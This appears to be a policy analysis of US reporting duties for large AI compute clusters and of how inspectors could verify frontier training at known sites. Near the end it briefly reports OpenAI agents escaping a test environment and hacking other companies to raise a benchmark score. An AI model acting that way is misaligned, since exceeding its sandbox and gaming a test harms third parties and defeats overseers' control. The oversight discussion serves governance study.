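As of December 2026, no federal rule requires the owner of a large AI cluster to report the cluster's location, computing power and use. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on clusters in 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it before the rule could take effect. The newest federal reporting requirements are based on electricity instead of computing power, and state AI laws cover companies' models rather than their data centers.

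### The 2023 order and the first survey

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies working on very capable general-purpose models to describe their training runs, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, according to the Federal Register (2024).

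The order required operators to report large clusters whether or not they trained models themselves. If it were still in force, Oracle would have to report Stargate Abilene even though OpenAI uses the chips.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, so it needed no new law from Congress. The 1950 Act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department already held this power by delegation and used it to survey other industries. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

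BIS also had to explain how AI relates to defence. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software will build advanced models into their products, so the government needs to know which companies can develop these models and whether the models are reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The argument justifies reporting on clusters better than reporting on safety tests, because a count of clusters, like a count of shipyards, measures industrial capacity, which the Act expressly allows the government to study.

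### What counted as a large cluster

The order contained a temporary definition that applied until Commerce wrote its own. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule with different wording. The table compares the proposed rule with the order's text, as quoted in Baxtel's *Biden orders companies to report large compute deployments to US gov*.

| Condition | Order's interim definition (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
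|---|---|---|
| Place | "Physically co-located in a single data center" | None |
| Network between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed for AI training | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparse calculations | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The most important change is that BIS dropped the condition about a single data center. Suppose a company puts 60,000 H100s in each of four neighbouring buildings and networks them together. It could argue that these are four data centers, each too small to report under the order. Under the proposed rule, the company would have had to count all 240,000 chips together. The rule might also have covered a cluster spread over two cities, but it did not specify whether a long-distance cable counts as "data center networking".

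Both definitions cover machines that are "transitively connected". Two machines count as connected if each has a link to a third, so a company could not avoid reporting simply by leaving out direct links between its halls.

The higher network speed suited the hardware of the time. Nvidia's A100 systems typically gave each chip a 200 Gbit/s connection to the wider network, and its H100 systems 400 Gbit/s. BIS did not specify whether the limit applied to each chip, each server or the whole connection between two halls.

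If the limit applied to the whole connection, a company could have avoided the rule by joining two halves of a campus with a slower line, but it would have lost computing time. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, exchanging corrections at 300 Gbit/s would take 53 seconds per step, more than twice as long as the computation.

### How many chips is 10²⁰ operations per second?

An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is:

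10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 101,000 H100s

The answer depends on the number format, which neither definition specifies. The same chips are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high again for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The table shows how far the threshold could move. The last row could apply only under the order, because BIS excluded sparsity from the proposed rule.

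| Way of counting | H100s needed | GB200s needed | IT power with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 101,000 | 40,000 | 87 MW |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 51,000 | 20,000 | 43 MW |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,000 | 10,000 | 22 MW |

A company with 30,000 GB200s could therefore be above or below the proposed threshold, depending on which number format it used to calculate their performance. BIS could have fixed this by specifying a format in the final rule. The estimates below use 16-bit performance.

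In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. For clusters, the number could realistically have been zero, because even Colossus 1, the largest known site that month, fell about 1% short of the threshold. Colossus 2 now has nearly fifteen times the threshold.

Probably 30 to 50 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database now exceed the threshold. The five largest certainly do. The other 94 average about 120 MW of IT power, or 104,000 H100e at the 865 H100e per megawatt used earlier for smaller sites. That average is almost exactly at the threshold, but a few very large sites pull it up, so fewer than half of the 94 are likely to be above the threshold.

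Not all of those sites would be reportable, because some belong to foreign companies and a campus can hold several separate clusters that each fall below the reporting threshold. The number of companies with a reportable cluster has probably grown much less than the number of sites, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute.

The order required Commerce to update its thresholds as the technology advanced. If the threshold had risen to match the largest known site, it would now be about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, and only Colossus 2 would be near it. An unchanged threshold would cover smaller and smaller buildings. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for sites opening in late 2027, a cluster at that threshold, with 101,000 H100e, would need only about 50 MW of IT power.

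### How the quarterly reports would have worked

As a first step, each company would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any cluster above the threshold that it planned to acquire or develop in the next six months, and any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company planning to open a cluster in early October, for example, would have had to give notice by April 15.

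BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have confirmed this each quarter, and could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row.

Six months' notice would have given BIS earlier warning than satellite images can when a company installs new chips in an existing hall or brings in a new tenant. It would also have let BIS learn about a 90-day training run before the run began, if the company had planned it that far ahead.

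However, the proposal did not require BIS to ask about a cluster's location or total computing power, although the order had named both. BIS's questions had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of the models, safety tests, and other risks to national security. BIS could add topics and would presumably have asked about location and computing power too.

It was also unclear whether the duty covered rented clusters. It applied to a company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, but SpaceXAI still owns the chips, so Anthropic could have argued that it had not come into possession of the cluster. Either way, it would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. If it used the campus only for smaller runs and inference, BIS might not have heard about the change of tenant.

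The rule covered American companies and their foreign branches wherever their hardware was, so a cluster that one of them owned in Malaysia could have been reportable.

### Why the rule never took effect

BIS asked for comments by October 11, 2024 on whether reports should be quarterly, where the thresholds should be, and how it should collect and store information that it called extremely sensitive. Critics of the order argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for defence and emergencies, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software companies.

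The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The comment period had ended 101 days earlier, and BIS never issued a final rule.

The revocation withdrew Commerce's instructions but did not change the Defense Production Act. Another president could quickly demand similar reports without going to Congress, as long as Congress keeps renewing the parts of the Act that expire. A later president could cancel the requirement just as quickly, so companies have little reason to build a reporting system for a rule that may last less than one presidential term.

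### The planned survey of data center energy

The most detailed federal questionnaire now in preparation comes from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency. It began with three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and asked each to report on at least one of its data centers there (EIA, 2026).

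In April the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. The letter from EIA (2026) lists their topics:

- annual electricity consumption and on-site power generation
- the type of data center, its floor area and its year of construction
- cooling systems and the ratio of total power to IT power
- "server metrics", which the letter does not define

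Abbey also planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by the end of September.

On November 27 the agency proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, which would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. A recent Nvidia site of that size has about 1,200 H100e, roughly 1% of the cluster threshold in the 2024 rule. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

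The survey is still a proposal. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the White House's budget office must then approve the form. The agency wants to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Voltgrid News also reported that the notice does not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer.

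The agency could probably make the survey mandatory. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, she and Senator Josh Hawley pointed out in their March letter that a 1974 law already lets the agency require data from facilities that use a lot of energy. Abbey also described a mandatory survey as the plan in a letter. But until the agency confirms this in the final form, it would be wrong to say that American data centers are required to respond.

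The public would learn little about any one campus even from a compulsory survey, because the EIA intends to publish only totals. It would collect the data under a 2018 confidentiality law that generally prevents statistical agencies from using a company's answers for anything except statistics. The EIA therefore could not pass the figures for New Carlisle to officials who wanted to know what Anthropic could train there. Companies may answer more honestly with that protection, but it makes the survey almost useless for supervising AI.

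### What utilities must report

Congress has also decided to collect information from electricity suppliers. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual form on which utilities report their sales. Utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

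The new figures should help regulators check who is paying for new power plants and lines. They are less useful for finding AI compute, because a utility that serves 30 data centers would presumably report one total for all of them, and that total would include ordinary cloud services. But if a small utility has a single huge data center campus as a customer, and the EIA publishes the new category for each utility, as it does for homes and businesses, anyone could see roughly how much electricity that campus bought in a year.

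They would still leave out some of the power used at campuses with their own gas plants. For instance, a utility's sales to Prometheus may not include what the campus gets from Williams's 400 MW of on-site plants. The EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots, so Form EIA-872 could give at least the agency the missing data.

Grid operators need more detail than annual totals. In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large power users in its 13 states, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more. A registry like this identifies individual sites because a grid operator must know where a large load connects.

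The 50 MW threshold also appears in NERC's draft reliability standards and in a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a site with a peak demand of 50 MW could power 42,000 to 49,000 H100e, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. Energy rules with this threshold would therefore reach AI sites less than half the size of those in the 2024 rule. They would also cover many sites with no AI chips.

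### A bill to publish data for each site

Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced a broader bill, the Data Center Oversight Act (H.R. 10950), in late October 2026. It would require the EIA to collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that other utility customers might have to pay. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reported that they would also have to reveal confidentiality agreements with public officials.

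A company that failed to report or gave misleading information could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. That is a serious penalty for an ordinary data center, but the maximum daily fine equals only about 20 minutes' worth of Colossus 2's computing at $2 per H100-hour.

The bill would help residents more than AI regulators. At Stargate Abilene, a statement of ownership could name Crusoe and Oracle without mentioning OpenAI. Energy use would give a rough idea of how many chips the site could run, but analysts can already estimate that from images. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

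### State laws about frontier developers

California and New York regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

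New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law requires a developer to disclose where it trained a model or how many chips it used. A company that files as a frontier developer has presumably trained at least one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it could have done so at Colossus 2 or at a site a fiftieth of the size. The laws apply to developers, so a company that only owns a campus and rents it out has nothing to report under them.

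This is a sensible design for laws about what models can do, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever the developer trained it, and a state would have difficulty inspecting campuses in other states. But it means the state laws cannot replace the cluster reports that Biden ordered.

### One campus under all these rules

New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, shows how the pieces fit together.

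Under the new federal law, the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, will report its sales to data centers, including the New Carlisle campus. It will also have to list the campus in PJM's registry, since the site needs far more than 50 MW. If the EIA goes ahead with its survey, Amazon will report the site's energy use, but the public will see that figure only as part of a total. Anthropic will send California information about its models.

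None of them has to tell a federal agency that the campus holds 818,000 H100e or that Anthropic is the user. Both facts are public because Amazon chose to disclose much about the site and Epoch AI estimated the rest. Under the 2024 rule, Amazon would have told BIS about the cluster and Anthropic would have told it about any run above 10²⁶ operations, so BIS could have combined the two reports.

### Are the reports worth the trouble?

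Cost is the weakest objection to the rule. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. At the $94.94 an hour that the EIA uses for its survey, the whole industry would have paid about $475,000 a year. At $2 per H100-hour, Colossus 2 produces that many dollars' worth of computing in about ten minutes.

The EIA survey would cost more in total because it covers far more companies, but each would pay little. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million, or less than nine hours and about $830 per response. These estimates could be too low, especially for a company that has to consult its lawyers on every answer, but the true figures would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter at a flagship campus. The European Union already collects annual energy data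 from sites half the size of the smallest that the EIA would cover.

Secrecy is a better objection. A rival that knew how much compute a developer would have in six months could guess when the developer's next large model was coming. A supplier could charge more if it knew a customer was short of capacity. But companies disclose a great deal when they have a reason to, as SpaceX did in its S-1. BIS would also have kept the reports confidential, which answers most of this objection as long as officials don't leak them.

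Security is a harder problem, because a government file listing every large cluster's location, users and defences would be very useful to a spy or saboteur. BIS intended to accept its quarterly notices by email, which raises doubts about how well it would protect them. The locations of flagship campuses are already public, so the main danger is in the descriptions of each company's security measures. BIS could store those separately, or inspect the measures on site and keep only the results.

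The government could use the answers for energy planning. Warren and Hawley want the data to check the technology companies' pledge on utility costs, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that researchers without good data have produced estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

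ARI wants Congress to require reports that also separate training from inference. This would be the first federal requirement to disclose what AI sites are used for, but the categories need careful definitions because much of the computing in reinforcement learning fits both. A developer could truthfully report that a campus did 70% inference in a year when most of its computing went into building the next model. The reports would be more useful if they separated computing for customers from computing for the developer's own research and training.

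A short form would provide most of the benefit for AI oversight. Owners could be required to report a cluster's location, owner, main users and total computing power, and to update the form whenever any of these changed substantially. They already know all four and can report them without revealing a model's design. The form would be much less intrusive than the 2024 rule, which also covered safety tests and security. It would identify the type of chip and the tenant, which outside analysts most often have to guess.

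### What each duty would disclose

The table compares what each rule or proposal would reveal about an individual site. "Capacity" means computing power or electricity, as marked.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Location | Capacity | Use | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's cluster rule | Proposed 2024, never in force | Cluster owners and developers | Required by the order, not listed in the rule | Computing power, likewise | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce |
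| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | No | No | No | Public and state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due January 2027 | Frontier developers | No | No | No | Public and state |
| Form 861 changes | Law signed, form not yet changed | Utilities | Utility's area only | Electricity sold, as a total | No | Public |
| PJM's large-load registry | Approved | Utilities | Probably | Electricity | No | PJM |
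| Form EIA-872 | Proposed for 2027 | Data center companies | Probably | Electricity, possibly servers | Unknown | EIA, with totals for the public |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Introduced October 2026 | Data center operators | Yes | Electricity | No | Public |

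## Do a few known sites make oversight of frontier AI feasible?

A government could track the largest training runs by watching a few known sites, but it would miss many smaller runs that also produce frontier models. Inspectors admitted to a flagship campus today could count the chips, read the electricity meters and question the staff. They could not independently check what the chips had computed, because the technology for that still needs years of development.

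### The argument in five premises

Compute oversight means supervising AI development through the hardware it runs on. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for it in 2024. They argued that AI compute is detectable, because large training runs need big facilities with a lot of power; excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and operations. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that algorithms and training data are much harder to find, withhold or count.

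Yonadav Shavit designed an early way to use these properties in 2023. Each chip would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matched them.

For a government to oversee frontier AI by watching a handful of campuses, five things have to be true:

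1. Developing a frontier model takes a large cluster.
2. Few places have one.
3. The government knows where those places are.
4. An inspector can find out what the chips there are doing.
5. Someone has the authority to act on what the inspector finds.

### How many sites would inspectors have to watch?

Whether oversight is feasible depends on the size of the training run. Fewer than ten sites could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and inspectors could visit all of them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for the same period, and most of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have at least that many. The sites it does not track hold about 21 million H100 equivalents, enough in principle for another 650 sites of that size. The real number is probably much lower, but it could still be in the hundreds.

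Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Frontier models need clusters that are large by ordinary standards, but such clusters are not rare.

Baker and colleagues face the same problem in choosing what to monitor. They define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, but suggest a practical scheme might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and 200,000 perform about 6 × 10²⁶. The higher threshold would save inspectors a lot of work, but it would miss most of Anthropic's recent models.

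Companies are easier to oversee than individual sites because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. A government could ask each company for a full list of its clusters and then check the lists. The flagship campuses are already publicly known, and the main uncertainty is about much smaller undeclared sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends checking such lists by tracking chips from the factory, partly because so few factories can make them. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better in 2023.

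Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 km away. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Such a system could confirm that a chip was in Texas, but not which building it was in.

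### How inspectors would check a declared site

A declared site is one whose owner has reported its location and capacity. For such a site, Baker and colleagues ask whether the developer did the computing it described, whether that computing followed the rules, and whether it accounts for everything the chips did. They also ask whether there are other large clusters that nobody declared.

A developer that wanted to break the rules would do it where the checks were weakest. If inspectors catch 95% of false descriptions and 90% of rule violations but only 30% of unreported computing, the whole system is only about 30% reliable. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification. Each, if fully developed, could be enough to answer all four questions, so one layer could make up for a weakness in another.

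A chip security feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, including the code and data used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an outsider test a model without seeing it and keeps the test questions secret from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

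Existing versions of this technology are probably not secure enough to rely on against a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing a million chips would cost $30 billion, about as much as all of Stargate Abilene. Ansari adds that Confidential Computing on GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

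**Network taps** would be separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. A secure computer would then check whether the sample matched the declared job. Both sides could examine the design of these devices, and owners could add some versions to existing clusters. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign their chip packages, because it would have to reach connections inside them.

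Sensors would measure the chips' electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. A separate cluster that both sides trust would rerun random parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Inspectors could then compare the electricity the site used with the amount the declared jobs should have needed.

The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also warn that a small, carefully chosen team might keep quiet, and that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

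| Layer | What it could show at a declared site | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Which code, data and model each chip used | On sale, but not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches the declared job | Needs development, and new hardware for the best version |
| Sensors and repeated work | Whether the declared jobs happened and account for the power used | Needs development and a trusted cluster |
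| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about and report | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in the developer's account | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Possibly any of these | In use, effectiveness unclear |

### How long would the missing technology take?

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it. Eight exist today in at least one form, including cloud billing records, power monitoring and export controls, but most of these monitor hardware or restrict access to it. Of the six methods for verifying a developer's claims, Ansari considers only physical inspection ready.

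Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the counters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

The second stage might go faster. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has the counter, chips without it will provide about 38% of compute after one year and 15% after two. However, manufacturers normally sell old designs alongside new ones for a while.

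*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees that most methods need years of work, but argues that inspectors with enough access can often do without them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The paper also estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious, noting that the designers of such processors expect strong physical security to take several years.

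The two also differ on limiting the connections between groups of chips. In an example from *Mechanisms*, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the rest of the data center. If the slow one carried one gigabit per second, the text of 10,000 reinforcement learning attempts would take 16 seconds to send. For the earlier trillion-parameter model, the corrections for each step of pre-training would take more than four hours.

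A group of chips limited in this way could serve customers but would be almost useless for a large pre-training run. It could still do much of the work of reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks leave the group as text, as its answers to customers do. Ansari considers such limits achievable soon if they apply to the cables between groups, but speculative if manufacturers have to build them into chips. New training methods that need less communication could make the limits less effective.

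### An inspector at a million-H100e campus

Suppose a campus has 1,000,000 H100e of compute, about as much as Stargate Abilene. The developer declares that it trained one model there for 90 days, using 10²⁷ FLOP, and that the other chips ran experiments and served customers.

The inspector begins with the hardware. If the chips are GB200s, the campus has about 395,000 of them in 5,500 racks. The inspector can check a random sample of racks instead of opening them all. If 1% of the racks differ from the declaration, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

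The inspector can use the chip count to estimate how much computation the site could have done. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s complete 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so the declared run would have needed about a third of the campus. The inspector can also practically rule out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in that time. Even with faster 8-bit arithmetic, a run that large would have required the whole campus to operate at 64% of its peak for all 90 days.

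Electricity and network records can then show whether a long training job took place. Ansari cites tests in which software used measurements such as power and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though the tests assumed that the operator would cooperate.

The inspector now knows that a large job probably ran in about a third of the halls, but not which model it produced. Today the only evidence of that would come from the developer's own records and staff. With a trusted cluster, the inspector could check the records by repeating parts of the run. Suppose the developer saved the state of the run every hour, which divides it into 2,160 parts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat 30 of them in about 40 days. If a tenth of the parts were false, the inspector would have a 96% chance of finding one. If only a hundredth were false, the chance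 would be 26%.

The rest of the campus is harder to check. If the sensors measured the site's total computing to within 10%, the inspector could miss up to 100,000 H100e. In 90 days, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The measurements would need to be accurate to about 3% to rule out one extra run of that size. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and taps to work best where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable.

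A giant campus is easy to find, but its computation is hard to account for completely because the same percentage error leaves more of it unaccounted for at a larger site. At a smaller site with 100,000 H100e, a 10% error would leave only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for.

| Question about the campus | With today's methods | With the missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a million H100e? | Yes, by sampling racks | Yes, continuously |
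| Could it have done the declared run? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a large training job take place? | Probably | Yes |
| Did that job produce the declared model? | Only from records and staff | Very likely |
| What did the other chips do? | Mostly unknown | Known within a margin of error |
| Was all the training done here? | Unknown | Only with checks at other sites |
| Is the model dangerous? | Only by testing the model | Only by testing the model |

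### What is a compute threshold good for?

A compute threshold determines which developers or sites have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risks, and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Ansari notes that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

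Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can usually estimate the size of a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. But training compute is a poor measure of danger. A model may be more capable than its training run suggests if it learned from a larger model's output or does more computing for each answer.

The most serious objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in about two years and 10²⁵ in about four. Hundreds of sites would soon be able to train a model that fewer than ten can train today.

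Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can work indefinitely. They think oversight should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others have those abilities. In this example, governments would have about two years to do so.

The reply is convincing if new abilities first appear in very large runs, but weaker if they come from better algorithms, as Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests they do. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover more universities and small companies.

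A threshold based on a company's total compute would avoid part of this problem. At the end of 2025, each of the five leading developers used at least 600,000 H100e. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would have covered them all, whatever the size of their runs, and exempted most start-ups. The government could use total compute to decide which companies to examine, then test their models to decide what restrictions to apply.

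### Training and inference in the same halls

A rule that limits training but not inference would be hard to check, even at a site full of sensors, because a data hall can switch between the two and reinforcement learning mixes them.

Baker and colleagues ask for an account of all large-scale computing. Inspectors would check whether the declared jobs, of every kind, together match the work the chips did, so they would not have to guess from a power reading whether a job was training. This is sound in principle but intrusive, because it means collecting evidence about customer requests as well as research. It also depends on the layers that are least ready.

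### Trade secrets and state power

Inspectors who see a developer's code, data or model could leak them, and a competitor or foreign government would pay a great deal for any of the three. The proposed solution is a secure "trusted cluster" to which the developer would send extensive records, and from which inspectors would receive only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The developer's guards could control the doors and cables while the inspectors controlled the machines.

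Until that exists, inspectors have to choose between seeing secrets and learning less. A government could begin by counting chips and reading meters, because these reveal little about a model's design. Nuclear inspections are similar in that officials of the inspected country accompany the inspectors throughout.

Abuse of state power is a harder problem than leaks. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute oversight, warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as a register of chips. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objected that the bill envisions comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing.

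The danger is greatest with chips that officials can switch off remotely. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed if its licence expires. At $2 per H100-hour, a mistaken expiry at a million-H100e campus would cost about $48 million a day. A government that controlled the licences for exported chips could also use them to threaten the countries that bought the chips.

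Supporters suggest requiring several governments to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues mention a milder option that lets the inspecting side see every licence but not refuse one. A government doesn't need special chips inside its own borders, because it can order a company to stop and enforce the order in court. A remote switch would therefore add little to domestic oversight, and most of its risks seem avoidable.

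### Would rivals admit inspectors?

A government may refuse foreign inspectors because it fears spying or because it intends to break the agreement. The United States and China have shown little sign of opening their AI data centers to each other. If only one of them accepts limits, it may fall behind while the risk from the other's models remains.

Baker and colleagues answer that rivals have cooperated after frightening events, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this information would have been useful in an attack. Nuclear inspectors may also treat a lack of cooperation, such as refusing an inspection, as a sign of a violation.

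These precedents show that enemies can inspect each other, but the nuclear agreements developed over decades and relied on equipment that both sides had tested. Two governments seem unlikely to accept chip sensors designed in a hurry during a crisis, so there is a strong case for building and testing them early, even if no agreement is in sight.

All five of the largest campuses are in the United States, so the American government could learn a lot about frontier development without waiting for any foreign country's permission.

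### Could an authority act in time?

A cloud company can already suspend a customer's account, and a government could order it to do so if the law allowed. In the United States, the Defense Production Act might provide a legal basis for inspections.

Even officials with a legal basis to intervene need to learn of a training run before it ends. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 20 days on the whole of Colossus 2, so a report on the previous quarter would usually reach them too late. Advance notice or a permanent monitor at the site would leave time to intervene.

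An order that covers only one campus may achieve little, because the developer could continue training from a saved copy at another site or rent chips from another company. The order would have to bind the developer wherever it worked, and officials would use the sites to check compliance.

No international inspection body has the power to stop a training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it reports serious violations to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to governments. An AI agency would probably work the same way. When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation and then, if necessary, investigating more closely, temporarily pausing work at the cluster or imposing limited penalties.

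### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 28, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but does not demand an immediate one. The signatories' reason is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

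A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can therefore pause alone, but the letter is about how everyone could slow down together and know that the others had done so.

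Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September and published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the plan's five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

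Most of the plan concerns developers, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Where officials would have to look | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developer | The evidence is in its tests and plans |
| Outside testing and audits | Developer | Testers need the model, wherever it runs |
| Evaluators inside companies | Developer | They need to see internal decisions |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Developer | A meter cannot show what a model is helping to build |
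| Power to block training | Both | The order binds the developer, and sites help show whether it obeyed |
| International tools for pacing (the July letter) | Mostly sites and chips | A foreign government is unlikely to let evaluators into its companies |

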